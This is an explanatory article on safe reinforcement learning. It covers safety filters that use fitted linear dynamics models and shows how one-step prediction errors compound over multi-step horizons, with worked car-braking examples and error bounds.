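# Learned linear dynamics models in safe reinforcement learning and the growth of prediction error over several steps

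## Learned linear models and safety checks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to control a system by trial and error. The system may be a robot, a car, or a simulation of one. Some errors do damage, so engineers can add a safety filter, a second program that checks each action before the system carries it out and changes any that would be unsafe. Many filters rely on a dynamics model, a function that predicts the system's next state from its current state and the action. A linear model, whose coefficients engineers fit to recorded data, makes the check quick, but it is only approximate, and its errors can grow when the filter predicts several steps ahead.

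### Safety during training

The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a car on a straight road. The action is whatever the agent can set, such as the car's acceleration. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores progress on the task, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

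Someone who only needs the final policy to be safe can train the agent in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and test the policy before release. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) take this approach in *SB-TRPO* and do not address safety during training. When an agent learns on real hardware, crashes can do real damage, yet the agent has to act to learn what its actions do. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that reinforcement learning promises a good policy only in the long run, and that a car exploring through random actions will almost certainly crash before then. Many algorithms for constrained tasks do not solve this problem because they reach safety only at convergence, according to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

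Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, define the stricter aim formally. Every policy that training produces must enter an unsafe state with probability below a given small δ. They exempt the first policy because nobody knows anything about the system before the first data come in. Vignola and colleagues avoid this exemption by assuming a prior model accurate enough to certify at least one safe policy before learning starts. Some such assumption is necessary for the first actions to be safe too.

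### Two meanings of "safe"

In the most common mathematical framework, the constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost within a limit. This suits a robot that has to finish its job before the battery runs out, but it is a poor way to prevent collisions. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy that crashes once in a hundred episodes satisfies the constraint. Wagner and colleagues cite a limit of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated test tasks, and object that no amount of failure is acceptable when failure is truly catastrophic.

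Subtracting a penalty from the reward has a similar weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is penalized 100 for a collision but may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. A big enough penalty can in principle fix this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how big the penalty must be for every unsafe action to rank below every safe one, but the agent then needs either the true dynamics or a model whose predictions always include the true next state.

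In the other meaning of safety, engineers define a set of safe states that the system must never leave. Filters built on linear models use this meaning, and "safe" has this meaning from here on. Engineers usually describe the safe set with linear inequalities, written together as $Gx \le h$, where $x$ is the state. Each row of $G$ and $h$ gives one limit, such as "velocity at most 1". Such a set is a convex polyhedron, a region with flat faces and no dents. Where the real safe region has dents, Anderson and colleagues cover it with several overlapping polyhedra and run the check once for each.

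### The linear model and its leftover error

A linear model writes the next state $x'$ as

$$x' = Ax + Bu + c + w.$$

The state $x$ has $n$ entries and the action $u$ has $m$. The constant matrices $A$ and $B$ hold the weights on the state and the action, $c$ is a constant offset, and $w$ is the one-step error, the difference between the true next state and the prediction $Ax + Bu + c$. For a car with position $s$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$, and time steps of 0.1, the model is $s' = s + 0.1v$ and $v' = v + 0.1a$, or

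$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad c = 0.$$

Physics supplies the coefficients here. For a less obliging system, engineers record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, and choose the $A$, $B$ and $c$ that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares, and it has a closed-form answer. Put each recorded state, its action and the number 1 into a row of a matrix $Z$, and the state that followed into the same row of a matrix $Y$. Then

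$$[A \;\; B \;\; c]^\top = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top Y,$$

which is the formula in *Online greedy identification of linear dynamical systems* (2022) with a column of ones added to produce the offset. There is no iterative training and no risk of stopping at a poor local optimum. The inverse does require varied data. If the car accelerated at the same rate in every recorded transition, the fit could not tell the effect of the action from the constant offset.

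The model has $n(n+m+1)$ coefficients, and each transition supplies $n$ equations, so $n+m+1$ suitably varied transitions are enough to determine the coefficients if there is no noise. The car needs four. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026) use SafeHumanoid, a simulated walking robot with 348 state dimensions and 17 action dimensions, in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*. It would need 366 transitions, even though its linear model has 127,368 coefficients. Noise raises the requirement. For a system that really is linear, *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) gives an error bound for $A$ and $B$ that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent experiments, so halving the bound takes four times as many experiments. The bound also improves when the experimenter applies larger random actions,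 which is a problem for safe learning because safety filters are meant to block such actions.

What remains in $w$ after the fit has several origins, and they respond differently to more data.

- Noise, such as gusts of wind, varies from one step to the next. It stays however long the recording runs.
- Wrong coefficients arise because noise in the recorded transitions leaks into the fit. Their contribution to $w$ is the coefficient error multiplied by the state and the action, so it tends to be larger far from the origin. More data of the right kind shrink it.
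- Missing nonlinearity is the part of the motion that no choice of $A$, $B$ and $c$ can reproduce. Air drag, for instance, grows roughly with the square of speed, and a straight line matches it only over a narrow range.
- Unseen variables, such as the slope of the road or the weight of the load, make the same recorded state and action lead to different next states.

Only the noise varies randomly from step to step. Drag pushes the same way every time, and a heavy load stays heavy for the whole trip, so errors on successive steps may well have the same sign.

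Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, observe that a linear model can represent a nonlinear system if, for every permitted state and action, the true next state lies within a fixed bounded set around the linear prediction. However, a strongly nonlinear system needs a large set, and a safety filter that has to allow for large errors will forbid many harmless actions.

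### What a safety filter does at each step

The agent observes the current state $x_0$, and its policy proposes an action $u^*$. The model predicts the states that would follow over the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon. These predictions depend on the later actions $u_1, \dots, u_{H-1}$ as well as on the first one, so the filter searches for later actions that keep every predicted state inside the safe set. If it finds some, the proposed action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter looks for the closest substitute that does have a safe continuation:

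$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}} \|u_0 - u^*\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gx_j \le h \;\text{ for } j = 1, \dots, H.$$

The system carries out $u_0$, the filter discards the rest of the plan or keeps it as a backup, and the procedure starts again from the new state.

Model predictive control (MPC), a standard engineering technique, also plans several steps ahead at every step, applies the first action and then plans again. As Ambadkar and colleagues explain, MPC chooses actions to do the task well and so replaces the policy, whereas a filter leaves the task to the agent and intervenes only when necessary. A filter can therefore be combined with almost any learning algorithm.

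Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call choosing the closest safe action projection. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they compare it with replacement, in which a fallback controller or a random safe action takes over, and with masking, in which the agent can choose only from safe actions. All three kept the system safe in their tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and replacement performed best on average, so the smallest possible intervention is not obviously the best one for learning. However, their filters used a model whose predictions cover everything the real system can do, an advantage that a learned model lacks. Provable safety in their sense requires such a model, and they consider the approach inapplicable without one.

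Sometimes no action passes the check, so the projection has no solution and, as *FAITH* (2026) notes, does not identify a least harmful action. Wabersich and Zeilinger address this by requiring each plan to end in a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. If the next search fails, the system follows the rest of the last successful plan. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends the idea beyond linear models, and *Physical AI* (2026) still describes predictive filters in these terms.

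A filter also changes what the agent learns, because the agent effectively trains in a protected environment. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), the agent may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it. This dependence is harmless as long as the filter stays on after training.

### Why linearity makes the check cheap

Feeding the linear model's output back in as its next input, with $w$ set to zero, gives the state after $j$ steps:

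$$x_j = A^j x_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} A^{\,j-1-k}(Bu_k + c).$$

The current state $x_0$ is a known measurement, and every action appears multiplied by a constant matrix. A limit $g^\top x_j \le h_i$ on a future state, where $g^\top$ is one row of $G$ and $h_i$ the matching entry of $h$, therefore becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{j-1} g^\top A^{\,j-1-k}B\,u_k \;\le\; h_i - g^\top A^j x_0 - \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} g^\top A^{\,j-1-k}c.$$

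The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the present and planned actions, and the right-hand side is a number, so the linear inequality on a future state is now a linear inequality on those actions.

Take the car at velocity 0.9 with a speed limit of 1, an example that Anderson and colleagues use with noise added. Without noise the velocity after one step is $0.9 + 0.1a_0$, and after two steps it is $0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1$. Keeping both at or below 1 requires

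$$a_0 \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_0 + a_1 \le 1.$$

If the agent proposes an acceleration of 0.5, the filter passes it, because any acceleration $a_1$ up to 0.5 on the next step completes a safe plan. If the agent proposes 3, the filter replaces it with 1, the closest permitted value, and the car must not accelerate on the next step.

A one-step check would have worked just as well for a speed limit, because the action changes the velocity at once. It does not affect the position until the second step. Suppose the same car is at position 9.85, must not pass a line at 10, and can brake no harder than $a = -5$. After one step it will be at 9.94 whatever the agent does, so a one-step check allows even full acceleration. After two steps it will be at $10.03 + 0.01a_0$, so a two-step check requires $a_0 \le -3$. But if the car brakes at exactly $-3$ and then as hard as it can, it reaches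 the line with a velocity of 0.1 and crosses on the third step. A three-step check gives the correct limit, $a_0 \le -3.5$. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. In their own braking example, the agent must look ahead for as long as the car takes to stop.

The filter minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities, which is a convex quadratic program. Adding steps adds inequalities but does not change the type of problem. Because the problem is convex, any solution that no nearby point improves on is the best one overall, and standard solvers find it reliably. Substituting the formula for $x_j$ removes the future states from the unknowns. With a horizon of 5, the SafeHumanoid filter therefore has to find only 85 numbers, 17 per step, although the state has 348 dimensions. Ambadkar and colleagues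 report average computation times per step from 0.23 milliseconds for a pendulum to 0.40 milliseconds for a simulated four-legged robot.

A modest amount of nonlinearity removes this convexity. If the car has a drag term, so that $v' = v + 0.1a - 0.05v^2$, the velocity contains the square of $a_0$ after two steps and the fourth power after three. After two steps, the boundary of the set of permitted action pairs already curves inward, so the set is no longer convex. A solver may then settle on a substitute action that is not the closest safe one, or miss a safe plan that exists. Some nonlinear filters work well enough in practice, but without the simple guarantee that the solver's answer is the best one. To keep using linear methods on strongly nonlinear systems, researchers often apply them to a lifted state, a longer vector of functions of the original state.

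The linear approach also needs less data because a filter that looks $H$ steps ahead requires only a one-step model. The formula for $x_j$ reuses the same $A$, $B$ and $c$ at every step, so any errors in them also enter the prediction at every step. The calculation above set $w$ to zero, but for a fitted model $w$ is never zero. Dean and colleagues found in simulation that a controller designed as though the fitted model were exact frequently made the real system unstable, even with plenty of data. Shortening the horizon limits the accumulated error, but the car at position 9.85 shows what a short horizon can miss. The competing methods differ in how a filter should act when its model is wrong and it still has to look several steps ahead.

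## How a one-step error grows over a multi-step prediction

Each step of a multi-step prediction inherits the errors of the steps before it. Let $x_k$ be the true state after $k$ steps and $\hat{x}_k$ the predicted one. Both start from the same measured state and follow the same actions:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + c + w_k, \qquad \hat{x}_{k+1} = A\hat{x}_k + Bu_k + c.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the actions and the offset and leaves a rule for the error $e_k = x_k - \hat{x}_k$:

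$$e_{k+1} = Ae_k + w_k, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Each step multiplies the old error by $A$ and adds a new one-step error. The error is $w_0$ after one step, $Aw_0 + w_1$ after two, and after $H$ steps

$$e_H = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} A^{\,H-1-k}\,w_k.$$

An early error is multiplied by $A$ many times, while the last one is not multiplied by it at all. The formula holds even if the real system is nonlinear, because $w_k$ is defined as the model's one-step error at the true state $x_k$. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) similarly notes that, for neural models, the derivation needs one-step errors only along the path the system actually takes. If the initial measurement is off by $e_0$, the total error gains a term $A^H e_0$, and *SJEPA* (2026) includes a corresponding term in its bound.

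In the braking example, an acceleration of $-3.5$ followed by full braking brings the car exactly to the line at 10 on the third step. Suppose the road slopes gently downhill and adds 0.01 to the velocity at every step, and the model has no term for this. The velocity error is 0.01 after one step, 0.02 after two and 0.03 after three. The position error after the same steps is 0, 0.001 and 0.003, so the car ends up 0.003 past the line. After 10 steps the position error would be 0.045, and after 50 steps about 1.2.

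### A general bound with three regimes

To bound the error without following every entry of $A$, suppose that the one-step error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, and that the model stretches the difference between any two states by a factor of at most $L$ per step. Mathematicians call $L$ the Lipschitz constant. For a linear model it is the norm of $A$, the largest factor by which $A$ can lengthen a vector. The recursion then gives $\|e_{k+1}\| \le L\|e_k\| + \varepsilon$, and repeating this $H$ times gives

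$$\|e_H\| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) \;=\; \begin{cases} \varepsilon\,\dfrac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}, & L \ne 1,\\[2mm] H\varepsilon, & L = 1. \end{cases}$$

If $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink at each step, so the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, however long the horizon. The bound grows in proportion to the horizon if $L = 1$ and exponentially if $L$ is above 1. The table below gives the bound for a state with a single entry and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Its last two columns give the longest horizon for which the bound stays within 0.5.

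| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Horizon for 0.5, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Horizon for 0.5, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 18 | 41 |

The three cases differ little over 10 steps, so a test at that horizon could easily fail to distinguish them. The last two columns matter more for anyone deciding whether to collect more data. At $L = 1$, a model ten times as accurate has ten times the usable horizon, but at $L = 1.1$ the same improvement adds only 23 steps.

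In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove the bound for systems with random transitions as well. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. They also show that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. The one-step error must stay below $\varepsilon$ at the states the system visits if $L$ is the model's constant, and at the predicted states if $L$ is the system's constant, as in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026).

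A small $L$ does not by itself make a model accurate. A model that predicts the same state whatever its input has $L = 0$, so its errors do not compound, but its $\varepsilon$ is very large. Asadi and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained neural network models of two standard balancing tasks, a cart with a pole and a pendulum, and capped the size of the network weights to limit $L$. They trained policies in these models and tested them on the real tasks. Policies from models with an intermediate cap did best, presumably because a tight cap prevents a good fit and a loose one lets errors grow.

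The error can equal the bound. Asadi and colleagues point out that if the true system multiplies the state by $K$ and the model does the same but adds a constant $\Delta$, the error after $H$ steps is exactly $\Delta(1 + K + \dots + K^{H-1})$. The error in the downhill road example is of this kind.

The three regimes follow from the algebra, but it is less certain which one applies in practice. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes $L > 1$ as the norm in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot makes and breaks contact with objects. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three regimes from an assumed constant. *Beyond a single latent space* describes its constants as conditional bounds on the rollouts considered and does not claim they are measured properties of its models.

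### Wrong coefficients

A single $\varepsilon$ fits badly when the error comes from wrong coefficients, because the error then grows with the size of the state and the action. An engineer can still find an $\varepsilon$ from the largest permitted state and action if both are bounded.

Suppose the real system is exactly linear with matrix $A$, and the fit returns a slightly different matrix $\hat{A}$. Without actions or an offset, the true state after $H$ steps is $A^H x_0$ and the prediction is $\hat{A}^H x_0$. Their difference follows from the identity

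$$\hat{A}^H - A^H = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \hat{A}^{\,H-1-k}\,(\hat{A} - A)\,A^k.$$

Multiplying out the brackets cancels every product except the two on the left-hand side. For $H = 2$, the right-hand side is $\hat{A}(\hat{A} - A) + (\hat{A} - A)A$, and the two copies of $\hat{A}A$ cancel. In each of the $H$ terms, the state evolves under the real system for $k$ steps, is multiplied by the coefficient error once, and then evolves under the fitted model for the remaining steps.

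Suppose a state has one entry that stays constant, so $A = 1$, but the fitted coefficient is 1.02. The prediction is 2% off after one step, 22% off after 10 steps, since $1.02^{10} = 1.22$, and 169% off after 50. Because the error compounds, it exceeds the 20% and 100% that adding 2% per step would give.

If the true coefficient is 0.9 and the fitted one is 0.92, the coefficient error is again 0.02, but both the true and the predicted state decay towards zero. Starting from a state of 1, the error $0.92^H - 0.9^H$ rises to about 0.086 after 11 steps, then falls to 0.01 after 50. The relative error keeps growing, and by step 50 the prediction is three times the true state. But safety limits are usually absolute, and for them an error of 0.01 is small.

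The error shrinks to zero here only because the state does. If the agent adds 0.1 at every step to hold the real state at 1, the fitted model predicts a drift towards 1.25, so the error grows towards 0.25 and never falls. A filter that tested this model only while the state decayed to zero with no input would underestimate the model's errors in normal operation.

### Why the spectral radius alone misleads

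Engineers often judge a linear system by its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) gives the standard rule for an existing error to which later steps add nothing. The error dies out if the spectral radius is below 1, and if it is above 1, almost every error grows without limit. When new errors arrive at every step, a spectral radius below 1 still keeps the total finite. It does not keep the total small. Consider

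$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^j = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9^j & j\,0.9^{\,j-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^j \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but the 1 in the upper right corner adds the second coordinate to the first at every step. A single error of $\varepsilon$ in the second coordinate therefore produces an error in the first that peaks at $3.9\varepsilon$ after nine or ten steps and then decays.

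If each coordinate of $w$ can be as large as $\varepsilon$ at every step, the largest total effect on the first coordinate is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the top-row entries over all powers of the matrix. The diagonal entries add up to 10 and the coupling entries to 100, so the error can approach $110\varepsilon$. Without the coupling, the limit would be $10\varepsilon$, the value $\varepsilon/(1 - 0.9)$ estimated from the spectral radius alone. After 10 steps, the worst-case error is already $33\varepsilon$, compared with $6.5\varepsilon$ without coupling.

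*Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) works through the general two-dimensional version, with different decay rates on the diagonal and an adjustable coupling. Such a matrix is non-normal, meaning that $AA^\top \ne A^\top A$ and its eigenvectors are not orthogonal. *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems* (2026) confirms that in strongly non-normal systems the cumulative effect far exceeds $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the spectral radius. The car's matrix is also non-normal. Both its eigenvalues are 1, but velocity errors feed into the position, so the position error grows with the square of the horizon.

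Replacing the spectral radius with the norm overestimates the error instead. If a vector's length is measured by its largest coordinate, the matrix above can stretch it by a factor of 1.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the geometric bound with $L = 1.9$ is about $10^{12}$, while the true worst case is 1.07. Adding up the actual powers of $A$ avoids both mistakes. For a limit $g^\top x \le h_i$, the worst error after $H$ steps is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $g^\top A^j$ for $j$ from 0 to $H-1$. Ambadkar and colleagues set a separate margin for each limit in a similar way.

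Coupling also makes a fitted model's stability sensitive to small errors in the matrix. If the lower left entry is 0.01 in the true matrix but 0 in the fitted one, the true matrix has eigenvalues 1.0 and 0.8, so the model settles down but the real system does not. *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems* describes this as a distance to instability much smaller than the spectral radius implies.

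In a nonlinear system, the matrix that carries the error forward changes from step to step. In *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, Pervez and Locatello (2026) study neural simulators of such systems and argue that temporary growth explains much of their long-range error, because researchers evaluate them over tens to hundreds of steps, before the growth has died away. They add a training penalty that makes the matrices more nearly normal and more alike from step to step. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a non-chaotic model of water waves, the network trained without the penalty was slightly more accurate than the penalized one at very short range but less accurate at longer horizons. Pervez and Locatello also write that temporary growth can occur even when every step is contractive. This is true if "contractive" refers to eigenvalues, but not if it means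 that every matrix shortens every vector, because then their product does too.

### Worst case and typical case

The bounds assume that every one-step error is as large as possible and in the most harmful direction, whereas random noise varies in both size and direction. If $w$ is independent from step to step and uniformly distributed between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, its standard deviation is about 0.006, and the variances of the contributions from each step add. At $L = 1$, the standard deviation of the total error is 0.018 after 10 steps and 0.041 after 50, compared with worst cases of 0.10 and 0.50. This standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

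The prediction error can still grow exponentially when one-step errors partly cancel. At $L = 1.1$, its standard deviation after 50 steps is about 1.5, which is an eighth of the worst case but still far too large for a filter with limits near 1.

A filter also cannot rely on errors cancelling when they are systematic, as with drag or a heavy load. In a system with one positive coefficient, a steady error at its maximum size produces exactly the worst case. With a coefficient of $-0.9$, steady errors largely cancel and their total tends to about half of $\varepsilon$, while errors that alternate in sign can add up to $10\varepsilon$. An engineer therefore needs to know how successive errors relate to each other as well as how large they are, and the average one-step error on test data does not measure that relationship.

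Average errors are more useful when the aim is a high total reward. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) shows that some earlier bounds on the error in predicted reward still hold when average errors replace maximum ones. A safety filter cannot simply make the same substitution, because the average error can be small even when a rare error is large enough to cause a crash.

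### Why learned models can do worse than their test error suggests

A test on held-out data measures one-step errors at recorded states. In a multi-step prediction, the later inputs are the model's own outputs. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains models for quadrotors, notes that at each step, the accumulated error shifts the state at which the model makes its next prediction. A neural network can then receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, and nothing constrains its output for those inputs.

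A linear model is less exposed to this problem because it uses the same matrix $A$ everywhere, so an odd prediction does not make the next one more erratic. But the real system may also leave the recorded region, and the one-step error can be much larger outside it. For example, a straight line that closely matches the drag term $0.05v^2$ around a velocity of 0.5 is off by about 0.0005 at 0.6 and by about 0.008 at 0.9, sixteen times as much. The model's predictions can therefore become less accurate if the agent learns to drive faster than it did during data collection.

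Planning adds a selection effect. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the errors in their predicted outcomes are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The plan that looks best is the one with the most favorable error, which will be about 2.5 standard deviations on average. A safety filter passes an action as soon as it finds one continuation that is predicted to stay inside the safe set, so a single over-optimistic prediction among many can make it pass an unsafe action.

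*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in models that plan from camera images. The planner picks routes that are short in the model's internal representation but impossible in reality. The researchers trained a correction that estimates whether the goal is reachable in the remaining steps, and success on a task with a wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. Their method also included training the model on multi-step predictions, so removing false shortcuts may not account for the whole gain.

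Falling prediction error does not guarantee better choices either. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tracked models of the same family through training. On a block-pushing task, prediction error fell by 82%, but the rank correlation between the predicted and actual quality of candidate plans rose only from 0.06 to 0.19. Most of the improvement was in error shared by all candidates from the same start, which does not affect their ranking. The shared error does matter for a filter, which compares each prediction with a fixed limit. Prediction error may therefore be a fairer measure of a filter's model than of a planner's, though the selection effect applies to both.

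### Measured error growth

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tried to find which of these causes matters most. Their main test system was linear, with three state variables and one action. They gave all three eigenvalues the same value, varied that value, and drew the couplings between the variables at random. They trained models, mostly neural networks, on 100 trajectories and measured the squared error at each prediction step on 100 others.

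The system's dynamics had the strongest effect. Errors grew quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. In clearly stable systems the error levelled off after a short horizon, and eigenvalues below 0.25 all gave similar results. More random noise raised the error but did not make it compound faster. The recursion predicts these effects and also the effect of system size. With every eigenvalue fixed at 0.5, the error compounded much more in larger systems, which had up to 81 state variables, because the added couplings increased the norm of $A$. When Lambert and colleagues capped the norm, the rate of compounding no longer rose with the number of variables.

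The experiment provides limited evidence about linear models in safety filters. Lambert and colleagues drew a new $B$ for every trajectory, so no model could learn the effect of the actions. Errors fell roughly a hundredfold when they set $B$ to zero, so much of the measured error came from the design of the test. They also compared the networks with a fitted linear model and with a model that always predicts zero. Both did about as well as the networks on the linear system, which mainly shows that a model can have a low long-range error and still be useless for control, as the one that predicts zero is. They acknowledge that errors usually level off when the predictions are already too inaccurate to use.

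More recent measurements also show, with some exceptions, that the system determines how fast prediction error grows. *Certified World Models* (2026) reports on a small network trained to predict one step of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Nearby states in the true system separate at an average exponential rate of 0.906 per unit of time. Three trained copies of the network had rates of 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977, which are within 1 to 8% of the true value, so a model that was accurate over one step was about as unstable as the system itself. At that rate an error grows tenfold about every 2.5 time units, so a tenfold improvement in one-step accuracy extends the prediction by only about 2.5 time units.

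*SmallWorlds* (2025) found larger differences between models on the same tasks. MoSim was relatively accurate at short range, but its errors grew exponentially, while three other models deteriorated much less as the horizon lengthened. *SmallWorlds* suggests that these three may gradually lose the details of the starting state and rely on general patterns of motion. If so, their stability resembles that of the zero predictor and is of little use to a filter that needs a particular car's future position.

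*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides indirect evidence of compounding error. It trained policies on predictions of one to five steps from one-step models, and on most tasks the policies performed best with one or two steps. This is a reason to keep rollouts short, although the book's attribution of the result to compounding error is an interpretation, and other causes are possible. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still treats compounding error as an obstacle, especially in tasks with a lot of contact. Some researchers avoid feeding predictions back into the model, as in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), and others include feedback in the prediction to stop the error from growing.

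### Linear growth in probability

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a result that seems to contradict exponential growth. The simulation lemma compares the total reward $J$ that a policy earns in the real system with the total $\hat{J}$ that it would earn in the model:

$$|J - \hat{J}| \;\le\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{P} - P\big\|_1.$$

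Here $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the true and predicted probability distributions of the next state, and the average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real system. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon, so $\gamma = 0.98$ corresponds to about 50 steps. For a fixed $V_{\max}$, the error grows linearly with the horizon. Fan and Ramadge call such errors quadratic because they measure them in units of the largest reward per step, and $V_{\max}$ is that reward times the horizon.

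The rate is linear because the lemma measures error in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals half the quantity inside the average. If the total variation is at most $\delta$ at every step, one can pair the real and predicted trajectories so that they separate with probability at most $\delta$ per step, and therefore with probability at most $H\delta$ over $H$ steps. The argument treats any separation, however small, as a complete failure, so the bound does not depend on how fast the distance grows afterwards.

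Both kinds of growth can occur in the same system. Let the true state follow $x' = 1.1x + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, and let the model be correct except for an offset of 0.01. The total variation between the predicted and true distributions is then about 0.04 per step. After 50 steps the predicted average is off by 11.6, as in the table, but the system has also amplified the noise, so the state has a standard deviation of about 26. The error is modest relative to that spread, and the total variation is only about 0.18. The predicted distribution is therefore still fairly accurate, although the state itself is very uncertain.

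Jiang attributes learned models' bad reputation for compounding error to the one-step error itself. Most deep learning models predict a single next state, and training minimizes its distance from the recorded one, but this does not make the total variation small. The total variation between two different exact predictions is always 1, the largest possible value, even if they are as close as 10.000 and 10.001. Jiang adds that a small distance is still good enough if the value of a state changes smoothly with the state, and gives linear control with normally distributed noise as an example where this works in theory and in practice.

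Safety limits are not smooth in that way. A car that moves from 9.999 to 10.001 crosses a limit at 10, even though its position has barely changed. Fan and Ramadge object to smoothness assumptions in general for a similar reason, giving the example of a robot that may fall over after a small push to one leg. A filter that checks a single predicted state against a limit therefore depends on distance, so the geometric bound applies.

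A filter with a probabilistic model could instead use the linear rate and add $H\delta$ to the predicted probability of a violation, but this addition is small only if the model is very accurate. In the example above, the offset of 0.01 would add as much as 40 percentage points over 10 steps. To guarantee an addition of at most 0.1 percentage points, the offset would have to be below 0.000025.

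## The case for one linear model with a worst-case error margin

A filter can rely on an inaccurate model if it allows for the largest error the model could make. In the downhill example, the car's true position after three steps is 0.003 beyond the predicted one. A filter that moves the line from 10 to 9.997 for that step keeps the car safe. The car must then brake slightly harder, with a first acceleration of $-3.65$ or lower, compared with $-3.5$ before. Engineers call this constraint tightening, because the filter plans with a smaller safe set than the real one.

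Ambadkar and colleagues argue that a filter with a worst-case error margin works well even when the model is a simple linear regression. In their view, a better model narrows the margin and gives the agent more freedom, but a crude one is enough for safety. In practice, the filter's usefulness depends on the size of the margin, because a margin wider than the safe set leaves the agent no permitted action.

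### A linear correction one step ahead

An early filter of this family looked only one step ahead and had no calculated margin. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use the term safety signal for any measured quantity with a limit, such as the temperature in a data center or a robot's distance from a wall. They predict the next value $y'$ of the signal from its present value $y$ and the action $u$:

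$$y' \approx y + g(x)^\top u.$$

A neural network takes the state $x$ and returns $g(x)$, which has one weight for each entry of the action. The prediction is therefore linear in the action but can be nonlinear in the state. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task before reinforcement learning began.

If the signal must not exceed $C$ and the agent proposes $u^*$, the closest permitted action is

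$$u = u^* - \left[\frac{y + g^\top u^* - C}{g^\top g}\right]^+ g,$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ turns negative numbers into zero. The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. For the car at velocity 0.9 with a speed limit of 1, $g$ is 0.1. A proposed acceleration of 3 would bring the velocity to 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. Dividing by $0.1^2$ and multiplying by 0.1 gives a correction of 2, so the car accelerates at 1, the same answer that the quadratic program gave. The formula needs no solver and takes three lines of code. It does assume that at most one limit forces a correction at a time, which Dalal and colleagues consider reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since one obstacle is usually the closest.

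In Dalal and colleagues' simulated tasks, an object had to stay inside a bounded region, and it never left during reinforcement learning. This excludes the random episodes used to train the network, which ended whenever the object broke a limit. Dalal and colleagues also set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for inertia. They chose this margin by hand rather than calculating it from the model's error.

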